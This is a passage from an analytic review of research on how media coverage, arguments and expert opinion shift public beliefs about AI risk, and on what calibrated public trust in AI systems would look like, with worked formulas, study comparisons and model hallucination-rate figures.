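The researchers say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously, but they propose that campaigners talk about everyday harms first, because the safeguards people demand in response, such as independent audits and testing before release, could also help prevent a catastrophe. This makes the study useful for choosing campaign slogans, but it is weak evidence about how the public forms its beliefs.

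### What a single reading can't show

Participants in all these belief experiments read one text or set of texts and answered questions in the same session. None of the researchers questioned them again later, so we don't know how long the effects lasted. They may have faded by the next day.

Repeated coverage could work in the opposite direction. Suppose someone reads an equally powerful article every week, and half of the accumulated effect fades between readings. The total effect S just after each reading would eventually settle where

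S = 0.80 + 0.5 × S, so S = 1.60

Regular reading would then have twice the effect of a single article. In practice, the tenth article probably adds less than the first, because most of its content is familiar. By 2026 most participants, including those in control groups, had already seen many stories about AI, so an experiment measures the effect of one more. That effect could be close to zero even if years of coverage had changed public opinion a great deal.

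People also usually see more than one side of a story. In September 2026, readers who saw warnings from AI companies could also read articles about what those companies stood to gain. If the two Georgia State effects added up, someone who read both articles would move by −0.40, half as far as someone who read only the negative one. But the more convincing article might cancel the other entirely, or readers might accept only the one that agreed with their existing view. None of these experiments gave the same person competing articles, so they can't show which of these happens.

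Many people read only the headline of an article, but researchers running experiments make participants stay on the page or test whether they understood the text. If only one in five people who came across the negative Georgia State article read it properly, and the others were unaffected, the average effect would fall from 0.80 to 0.16.

Nearly all the participants were paid members of online panels. The effects are real for the people who took part, but others may respond differently. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that Prolific's members are typically unrepresentative in age and education. They may also read more carefully than most people, because they can lose their payment for careless work.

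Participants may also guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. Someone who reads five headlines about AI destroying humanity and then rates how dangerous AI is can easily work out the study's purpose. Brodeur and colleagues excluded people who could not name AI and the environment as the study's two subjects, so everyone they analysed knew the topic.

The results suggest that participants did more than repeat the text. When asked what the text said about AI's effect on the environment, readers gave average answers above +70 for the positive versions and below −70 for the negative ones, but their own opinions moved much less. Participants who wanted to be helpful might still have shifted their reported opinions partway toward the text. A follow-up survey a few weeks later, presented as unrelated, would reduce this problem and show whether the effect lasts.

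### How the effects compare with the gap between the public and experts

The experiments used different scales, but dividing each shift by the length of its scale allows a rough comparison. For example, a scale from 1 to 5 is four points long, so a shift of 0.28 is 7% of its length.

| What people read | What they rated | Shift | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.25 to +0.28 | 6–7% |
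| The same, Study 3 | The same, 1–10 | +0.31 | 3% |
| Negative article (Georgia State) | AI's future impact, 1–7 | −0.80 | 13% |
| Positive article (Georgia State) | The same | +0.40 | 7% |
| Negative text on energy (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's effect on the environment, −100 to +100 | −29.4 | 15% |
| The same | AI's effect on humanity, −100 to +100 | −10.5 | 5% |
| Negative instead of positive article (Brauner and colleagues) | Safety of robots, 0–100 | −5.6 | 6% |

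In Pew's 2024 surveys, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States and 15% a negative one, compared with 17% and 35% of the public. If a positive answer counts as +100, a negative one as −100 and anything else as 0, the experts' average is +41 and the public's is −18, a gap of 59 points, or about 30% of the 200-point scale.

The positive Georgia State article moved people's answers by 7% of the scale. If it had the same effect on Pew's question, it would close a little under a quarter of the gap, at least until the effect wore off. It might close more, because Pew's question doesn't separate mild opinions from strong ones, and the true gap would be smaller if most people on both sides held mild opinions.

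One-sided coverage could therefore plausibly account for part of the gap, particularly if people see it repeatedly. A single article is far from enough to explain the whole gap. Experts and the public also differ in their jobs, income and experience with AI, which none of these experiments changed.

Alarming coverage can move the public closer to experts or further from them, depending on the question. The public is already more negative than experts about AI's overall effect, so alarming coverage would widen that gap. But LEAP's public group gave a major AI accident or attack a much lower chance than its experts did, so an article that made people think such a disaster more likely would bring them closer to the experts.

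Existential headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability by a quarter of a point, but that change can't be converted into a probability of extinction and compared with the 5% median among AI researchers. A reader who moves from 2 to 3 on the scale might have gone from 0.1% to 1%, or from 5% to 20%.

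## Do arguments and expert opinion change people's minds?

Arguments about AI risk change some people's estimates of the danger, usually by a few percentage points and not always upwards. If the public followed experts, telling people what experts think should change their estimates too. The few tests so far suggest that it can, but that it sometimes makes people less concerned, because many already put the risk higher than the median AI researcher does. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the effect of telling people how widely AI experts disagree.

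### Arguments with and without counterarguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest of four rounds. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate. Ten of the texts were arguments from AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The eleventh, a control, was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only a case that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

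In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If about 100 people went up and 75 went down, a gap that large would appear roughly 6% of the time even if the texts had no effect. The arguments ranked roughly as follows:

| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Raised them most | AI gives some people the power to impose values others would hate; AI speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies; events move too fast for humans to control |
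| Raised them less | AI becomes a more capable "species"; skilled AI agents pursue harmful goals; people hand over decisions to more competent systems |
| Near the bottom | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside; AI's effects will be very large; competition leads to outcomes nobody wants; the music control |
| Lowest | Experts give extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial chance, such as 5% |

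Only about 45 people read each text, so the exact order is unreliable. If individual changes vary by around 10 points, the average for 45 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points (10 / √45), which is larger than the overall effect. The music text also ranked third when people rated how compelling the arguments were. They may have been judging the claim that AI would change music, which is easy to believe.

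In an earlier round, when AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The counterarguments are the most likely cause, but other differences between the rounds could have contributed, because AI Impacts didn't randomly assign who saw counterarguments.

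One possible explanation is that people already knew the arguments but not the replies. For example, one argument holds that humans dominate other animals because they are smarter, so smarter AI would dominate humans. A counterargument is that elephants are much smarter than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. Suppose someone starts at 20%, or odds of 0.25. If a familiar argument leaves those odds unchanged and a new counterargument halves them to 0.125, the probability falls to about 11%. This person could sincerely call the argument compelling and still lower their estimate, as many participants did. Participants also saw no replies to the counterarguments.

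*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with random assignment. In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and showed some of them a fictitious political statement about AI, automation and jobs. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. A combined statement raised it by 4.0, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1), so the optimistic message weakened the effect of the pessimistic one but did not reverse it. However, the statements also promised policies, and the question was about government action, so people's beliefs about the danger may have changed by a different amount.

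### When the argument is what experts think

The appeal to expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' test, although campaigners use it constantly. A simple model of deference can explain why. Someone who gives experts some weight w will move from their own estimate towards the experts':

new estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × experts' estimate

Before reading anything, participants gave a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. The text they then read mentioned 5%. If people gave that figure a weight of w = 0.2, a person at 24% would fall to 20.2%, and a person at 1% would rise to 1.8%. The average would fall because people were listening to experts. The result therefore gives little support to using expert opinion to raise concern, but it is compatible with the hypothesis that the public follows experts.

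This is still only weak evidence because the groups were small. AI Impacts has published its data, so someone could check whether people who started above 5% lowered their estimates and people who started below it raised theirs. They would need to compare the changes with those in the music group, because people who first give an unusually high or low number tend to give a less extreme one the second time anyway.

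The choice of experts would also determine whether estimates rise or fall. Citing the safety leaders' median of 25% would raise most of these participants' estimates, and citing the superforecasters' 0.38% would lower nearly all of them.

A larger experiment tested how people respond to expert predictions about jobs. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or one of three texts. Each text described experts' predictions that AI would replace workers in many professions, and gave the date as 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the texts increased concern about unemployment but didn't change support for a basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

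UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the text with the 2060 forecast, not those with nearer dates, significantly raised worry about job loss. Perhaps people found 2060 more believable, since the survey took place in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. Menon and Zhang didn't measure whether people believed the forecasts, so they can't confirm this explanation.

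People may respond more to expert information about something they know well. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers told tax firms how much of certain jobs AI could automate. The firms revised their beliefs about those jobs, and firms told about tax advisers and auditors also raised their estimates for tax clerks. Employers can check such a figure against the work in their own office, but few people have similar experience to help them judge a forecast of extinction.

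In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment on AI and the environment, the source of a text hardly mattered. But even the news version reported scientists' findings, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have reacted to the claim without scientists behind it.

### Why some measures overstate persuasion

Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants to make the public more aware of existential risk, has reported much larger effects. Its *Paper Summary* covers ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch people. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered again.

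Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of participants, and 40% on average, named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. But a person who has just watched Stephen Hawking warn about AI will probably think of AI when listing threats, whether or not the warning convinced them. The first questionnaire had also asked about extinction from AI, which alone could have put the idea in people's heads. A control group that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated video would have shown how many people named AI for these reasons alone.

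On the probability question, the Observatory counted anyone who gave a higher number the second time as more aware, and grouped people who gave a lower number with those who didn't change. If 100 people answered twice without reading anything, and 20 happened to go up and 20 down by the same amount, the average would stay the same, but this method would count 20 of them as more aware. The average estimate avoids this problem because falls cancel out rises. It increased from 13.5% to 20.3%, but there was no control group, so some of the increase could still come from answering twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

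Asking people whether a text changed their minds can produce even higher figures. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading for an average of three minutes. But it is easy and polite to agree that a text was effective, so actions are a harder test. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, nearly 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI, and about 3% did.

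The Existential Risk Observatory repeated its study in April 2023, showing each of seven media items to 50 Americans. *AI X-risk in the News* reports that average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item, and suggests that trusted outlets persuade people more. The results don't fit this well. Articles in *Time* produced both the largest increase and one of the two smallest, and a Fox News video raised estimates about as much as an article in *The Economist*, which participants trusted far more. The items' arguments may have mattered more than their publishers.

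Before participants read or watched anything, the share who listed AI as a cause of extinction was 6.9% in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory suggests that coverage of ChatGPT was responsible for the difference. That is plausible, but the earlier group included Dutch people and the later one didn't, and many participants had probably used ChatGPT themselves.

### An audience that chose to listen

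The Harvard event in March 2026 gave people much more time with the arguments. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

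The median estimate of existential risk rose by one answer range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because each range spans 20 points, the median can move by that much when a few people near the middle change their answers.

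The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Knew about the arguments beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this if the arguments themselves were persuasive, since people who had heard them before would already have taken them into account. But the survey asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, so someone whose view had just changed a lot might have decided that they hadn't known much before. The "expert level" row contains only ten people, and two of them account for the fall.

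The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains at least part of why their initial estimates were so high. Self-selection doesn't by itself explain why the estimates rose, but people who choose to attend may be unusually open to the arguments, so the same talk might persuade fewer people in a randomly chosen audience. Another 40 people answered only the first questionnaire, and some may have left unconvinced. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise for everyone who answered the first questionnaire would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4 (6.4 × 89 / 129). Some who stayed may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll.

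Kestin's counterarguments didn't lower the average, whereas the written ones in AI Impacts' test seem to have done so. One difference is that Soares could answer Kestin's. His side did worse when both sides had prominent experts. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a three-point swing against Bengio and Tegmark. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 92% of the audience said beforehand that they could change their minds. Problems with the final vote meant that some people had to vote later by email, so a three-point change could easily come from who bothered to vote.

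### Why people reject an expert warning

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of the Center's aims was to make it widely known that many experts took the danger seriously. When Rethink Priorities polled Americans on the sentence, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

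Rethink Priorities then asked a new group of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. One answer could fit several categories:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
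| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was partly a response to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some people wrote that AI was a problem, but not on that scale. They might accept a 5% chance of extinction, or support strict regulation, and still reject the statement. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%), and many respondents mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out.

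Only about 7% of the whole sample (23.4% of 31%) said that AI wouldn't cause extinction. More people may have thought so without writing it down, including some who agreed with the statement. People also don't always know why they hold a belief, so answering the objection they give might not change their minds. The sample came from Prolific, and Rethink Priorities didn't weight it to match the population.

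Better technology could weaken the "not yet" objection even if no one argues against it. In 2023, for example, one person wrote that Siri couldn't even take down text messages reliably. A campaign can also try to answer the objection by discussing present problems first. In focus groups in July and August 2026, Engagious found that the most convincing case for safeguards began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in, and then turned to future catastrophes. This case appealed to both liberals and conservatives, but focus groups can't show whether the order made it convincing.

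### Telling people that experts agree, or that they don't

Research on climate change suggests what might happen if people learned what AI experts think. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model, in which people who hear that nearly all climate scientists agree first raise their estimate of that agreement. This makes them more convinced and worried, and then more willing to support action. PsyPost's *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* reports that brief exposure to climate misinformation can lower people's estimate of that agreement, which tends to reduce their worry.

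Landrum and Slater describe a lively dispute about the model, in which critics question the statistics and some researchers have failed to replicate the results. One difficulty is that the effect is often indirect:

indirect effect = a × b

Here *a* is how much the message raises perceived agreement, and *b* is how much support rises with each extra point of perceived agreement. If *a* is 10 points and *b* is 0.2, the indirect effect is 2 points. Random assignment makes the estimate of *a* trustworthy, but researchers usually estimate *b* from a correlation. People who already support climate action may assume that scientists agree with them, which would make the estimate of *b* too high.

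*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the model to AI. In two experiments, messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI research indirectly, by making people perceive more agreement among scientists. The messages were about socially beneficial AI, so the experiments don't show whether experts can raise or lower concern about AI's risks.

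Experts have no equivalent consensus on the probability of an AI catastrophe. An honest message would have to describe their disagreement or make a weaker claim, for example that most experts in one survey thought catastrophic risks deserved researchers' concern.

Describing disagreement could make people trust experts less. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), based on a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that people also learn about the scientists themselves from a message about consensus. Someone who learns that one group of forecasters estimates the risk at 0.38% and another at 25% might similarly conclude that nobody knows and go back to their own intuition.

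Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that admitting uncertainty about a figure reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when they described the uncertainty in words instead of giving a numerical range. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, on subjects such as unemployment and global warming. But a range around an official statistic is different from a dispute between experts, because the range usually comes from one source using an accepted method, while AI experts disagree about which methods and evidence to use.

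Researchers could run the missing experiment by giving one group the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, a second group the full range of expert medians, and a third group nothing. They would then ask everyone for their own estimate, their confidence in it and their guess at what experts think. If people follow experts, the first group's estimates should move towards 5%, whether they start above or below it. The second group should become less confident if they take the disagreement seriously.

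### Arguments compared with headlines

Measured as a share of the scale, arguments don't clearly persuade people more than headlines do:

| What people read or watched | What they rated | Average change | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five headlines and openings about extinction (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3–7% of the scale | Yes |
| One argument without counterarguments (AI Impacts) | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 points | Music text |
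| One article or video, December 2022 (Existential Risk Observatory) | Chance of extinction from AI | +6.8 points | No |
| One article or video, April 2023 (Existential Risk Observatory) | The same | +4 to +11 points | No |
| An hour of talk and questions (Harvard) | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | +6.4 points | No |

The probability scales run from 0% to 100%, so one point is 1% of the scale, but a capability rating isn't a probability. The larger changes in probability also come from the studies without a control group, so the weaker designs may partly explain them.

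None of these studies measured how long the changes lasted. The Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect tends to persist, which would leave about 3.4 of its 6.8 points. The effect of an argument might last longer than that of a headline, because someone who remembers the reasons can work out the conclusion again, but it might also fade as soon as the person hears a good reply. More time doesn't guarantee more persuasion, since weeks of debate barely changed the sceptical forecasters' views in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

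## What would calibrated public trust in AI systems look like?

Public trust in AI systems would be calibrated if people trusted each system about as much as was warranted by its reliability at the task in question. People could agree with experts and still be miscalibrated, because experts can misjudge a system too. If a translation program gets 95% of sentences right, someone who expects 95% is calibrated even if most experts would have guessed 60%.

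### Calibration, resolution and specificity

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on autopilots, factory controls and other machines, and AI researchers still use its definitions. It defines trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something.

Calibration is how closely trust matches what a machine can do. Trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities is overtrust. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to notice that an automated navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short of them is distrust, which can lead people to reject useful machines, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

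Resolution is how much a person's trust varies with a system's capability. Someone who trusts a very good system only slightly more than a very bad one has poor resolution. Specificity is how narrowly a person's trust applies. With high functional specificity, they trust the same chatbot to different degrees for different tasks. With high temporal specificity, their trust changes when its performance does, for instance after an update.

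Trust is also different from reliance, which is acting on a system's output. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves. An employee may distrust software but rely on it because her manager insists. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) observes that a person who appears to rely on an AI system's advice may have already reached the same answer.

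A user's trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is, so a high trust score alone can't show whether people trust a system too much. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes this point about questionnaires that ask only for overall trust.

Calibrated trust may also need the right cause. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that, in research on automation, trust counts as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone might trust a medical chatbot the right amount because it is friendly. If an update made its advice worse but left it just as friendly, they would trust it as much as before. Public views of AI risk could likewise match expert views without being based on them.

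### Well-placed trust

In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. Other people trust too little. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gave the example of parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed their children to measles.

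O'Neill thinks opinion polls are a poor guide to whether people place trust well. Most people asked whether they trust primary school teachers would sensibly reply, "To do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. A single poll answer about all teachers hides the judgement that goes into placing trust well. In 2007, Ipsos MORI found that 90% of people in Britain generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. These figures don't show whether people could tell an honest journalist from a dishonest one.

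High trust isn't evidence of trustworthiness. O'Neill mocks the advertiser's argument that 50,000 people who buy a biscuit can't be wrong. A poll finding that most people trust AI would be no better evidence that they should.

Her criticism applies most strongly to broad questions. A poll could ask about specific tasks and compare the answers with test results, which would preserve much of the detail she wants.

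### Trust in the system, its maker and its regulator

"Do you trust AI?" could be a question about at least four things:

| What a person might trust | What they would expect | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A system at a task | This chatbot will summarise a contract correctly | Its results on similar contracts |
| The company that makes it | It will protect users' data and disclose faults | Whether it has kept earlier promises |
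| The regulator | It will find dangerous products and act | How it has handled earlier cases |
| The technology as a whole | AI will do more good than harm | Effects across society, many of them still to come |

A person can give four different answers without contradicting themselves. Many of the Americans who told Pew they had little confidence in AI companies may still trust a chatbot to check their spelling. Studies of trust between people support the distinction. Lee and See find no reliable relationship between how much people trust in general and how much they trust a specific person. Employees' trust in a supervisor depends on the supervisor's ability, integrity and goodwill, while their trust in the organisation depends more on whether it supports them and treats them fairly.

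The four are still connected. If a company has concealed faults before, people have reason to doubt its published test results, and so to trust its products less. But a company's honesty doesn't make its products accurate.

### Bias, error and resolution as numbers

For each task, let t be a person's trust, expressed as the probability they give to the system being right, and let r be its actual reliability. Three quantities then describe how well the person's trust fits:

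bias = average of (t − r)

error = average of |t − r|

resolution = Cov(t, r) / Var(r)

Bias shows whether someone trusts too much or too little overall, and error shows how far off they are on a typical task. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Dividing it by the variance of r gives the resolution, the average rise in trust for each unit increase in reliability. A resolution of 1 means trust rises as fast as reliability, and 0 means it doesn't rise.

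The figures in this example are invented:

| Task | Reliability | Group A's trust | Group B's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a news article | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Answering a tax question | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Picking next month's best share | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| **Average** | **0.68** | **0.68** | **0.58** |
| Bias | | about 0 | −0.10 |
| Error | | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Resolution | | 0 | 1 |

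Group A's trust is too low by 0.27 on the first task and too high by 0.28 on the last. These errors cancel out, so a poll of average trust would make the group look perfectly calibrated. Group B is too cautious on every task, but it knows which tasks the system does well.

Averaging across people can hide errors in the same way. If a system is right 70% of the time, and half the public thinks it is right 95% of the time while the other half thinks 45%, average trust is 70% even though everyone is off by 25 points. This is a realistic danger, because *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) argues that when nobody understands a system, even a perfectly safe one, people either accept it blindly or reject it outright.

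People who tend to trust aren't necessarily less discerning. Lee and See describe an experiment on automation whose reliability stayed constant. People who had scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who had scored low detected 18.7%. This is some evidence against assuming that trusting people are gullible, though it is a single, surprising result.

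The formulas work only if t and r are on the same scale, so a trust rating of 4 out of 5 can't be compared with an accuracy of 80%. *CRiDiT* (2026) shows this problem in a testbed that estimates trust and trustworthiness separately while people use an AI system. Every session was classified as having too little trust before the user and the system had exchanged any messages. The testbed's initial values produced this result, so it isn't evidence about the users.

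### How much reliability is enough?

Calibrated trust doesn't by itself show whether to rely on a system, because that also depends on the stakes. Suppose that a correct output brings a gain G, a wrong one causes a loss L, and ignoring the system brings neither. Relying on it is worthwhile on average if

r × G > (1 − r) × L, or equivalently r > L / (G + L)

If a bad song recommendation does a tenth as much harm as a good one does good, a system's recommendations are worth following when more than 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%, of them are good. If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 99%. Someone could therefore accept a system's advice about music and refuse its advice about medicine while believing that it is 90% reliable at both.

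In the invented example, suppose gains and losses are equal, so the threshold is 50%. Group A relies on the system for all three tasks, including picking shares, which the system usually gets wrong. Group B correctly relies on it only for the first two. If a mistake does four times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold rises to 80%. Group A then never uses the system, while group B still correctly uses it for summaries. Group A does better only when the threshold is between 30% and 40%, because it correctly uses the system for shares and group B is too cautious to.

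These calculations assume that doing without the system brings no gain or loss. But the alternative may be a person who also makes mistakes. If that person is right with probability q and the gains and losses are the same, the system is the better choice when r > q. A chatbot that gets 70% of tax questions right is a poor substitute for a good accountant, but it may be better than guessing.

Members of the public already consider stakes to some extent. In the survey behind *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), one person said they would never rely on AI in a legal dispute because it isn't always reliable. Another warned against blind reliance but thought AI could help by pointing out things people had overlooked. The two may have judged AI equally accurate. Losing a case is expensive, whereas a person can check a suggested point before using it, so a wrong suggestion wastes only a little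 time.

### Why "AI" has no single reliability

Leading AI models differ enormously in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions and calculates what it calls the hallucination rate. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains, this is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

so it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

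A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The table combines the rates with the firm's other scores for three of the models. The last two columns, and the 65% for Claude, are calculated from rounded figures. The final column ignores partially correct answers.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Wrong answers, out of answers given |
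|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. Argon is the least likely to give a wrong answer but leaves about half the questions without a correct one. For a user who accepts every answer, the best model depends on how the harm from a wrong answer compares with the benefit of a right one. Claude is best if the harm is less than about 0.6 times the benefit, Argon is best if it is more than about four times the benefit, and Carbon is best in between. Artificial Analysis' net score weights the two equally, which puts Carbon first.

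The firm has removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures don't measure error rates in everyday use. They also cover only factual recall, and even there the ranking changes with the subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* summarises a research paper in which models from three different companies led across six domains, including law, health and software engineering.

Reliability also changes quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% between one OpenAI model and its successor, but by November it had risen to 59% for the newest model. Someone who says they trust ChatGPT may be thinking of a model that OpenAI has already replaced. No single level of trust in "AI" could therefore be correct for every system, task and month.

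### Is trust more than a prediction?

Many philosophers would object that the formulas measure confidence rather than trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If you rely on a colleague to bring you lunch but she has made no commitment to do so, she hasn't betrayed you when she doesn't. If the two of you regularly eat together and have discussed tomorrow's lunch, you might reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology if she brings nothing. On this view, people can rely on chairs and the weather but can't trust them, because neither makes commitments.

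The objection is persuasive about companies and regulators. A chatbot might answer 95% of questions correctly while its maker broke a promise not to sell users' conversations. A user who then said "I don't trust it" wouldn't be miscalibrated, since the complaint isn't about accuracy. Some people might also object to an AI judge even if it made fewer mistakes than human judges, because they think a person should take responsibility for a prison sentence. It would be a mistake to call that concern distrust, and accuracy figures wouldn't address it.

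The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can also be justified by the value it brings. Parents might trust a teenager with the house slightly more than her record warrants, hoping that this will make her more responsible, but the public can't make a chatbot more accurate by trusting it.

Calibration applies to only one part of trust, the expectation that a system will perform well. Researchers measuring public trust would have to ask about commitments and fairness separately, or they would count moral objections as factual mistakes.

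### Judging what one can't check

Few people can test an AI system themselves, so most need someone trustworthy to do it. O'Neill regards audits as a source of indirect evidence. For example, a parent who knows little about teaching can read an inspector's report on a school. Similarly, when experts disagree, a layperson can use clues about their records and interests.

The value of an auditor's approval depends on how often the auditor rejects unreliable systems. Suppose that half of 100 systems are reliable enough for a task, and that an auditor approves 90% of the reliable ones and 30% of the unreliable ones. It approves 45 reliable and 15 unreliable systems, so an approved system has a 75% chance of being reliable. If the auditor approved 80% of the unreliable ones, perhaps because it didn't want to lose the companies' business, the chance would be only 53%, compared with 50% before the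 audit. A layperson who can't follow the tests may still be able to find out who pays the auditor and whether it has ever rejected a system.

O'Neill warns that accountability often fails to inform the people it is supposed to inform. Patients sign consent forms they can't understand, and school league tables are easy to read but treat the same grade in different subjects as equivalent. Similarly, a 300-page safety report on an AI model could be too hard for the public to understand, and a single safety score could treat different risks as equivalent.

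In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill said polls had generally shown trust falling while accountability grew, and took this as a sign that something had gone wrong. In the TEDx talk, she found little evidence of a decline. Even if trust did fall, people may have become better calibrated, because an audit that uncovers real faults should lower their trust.

Auditors need checking too, and so do the people who check them. In a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, O'Neill accepts that this problem has no complete answer, and says that people need trust because every guarantee is incomplete. One kind of evidence of trustworthiness takes hardly any expertise to judge. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions, which would be expensive if the socks were bad. An AI company that agreed to pay for its system's mistakes would give similar evidence,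 at least about losses that money can make up for.

### Catastrophe without a track record

No one can measure reliability at avoiding human extinction by counting successes and failures. A few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence about the risk. Suppose the annual chance of catastrophe is constant, at either 1% or 10%. The probability of four years without one is 0.99⁴, or 96%, in the first case and 0.90⁴, or 66%, in the second. Four such years therefore favour the lower figure by only about 1.5 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 31 years, and the real risk wouldn't stay constant while the technology changed.

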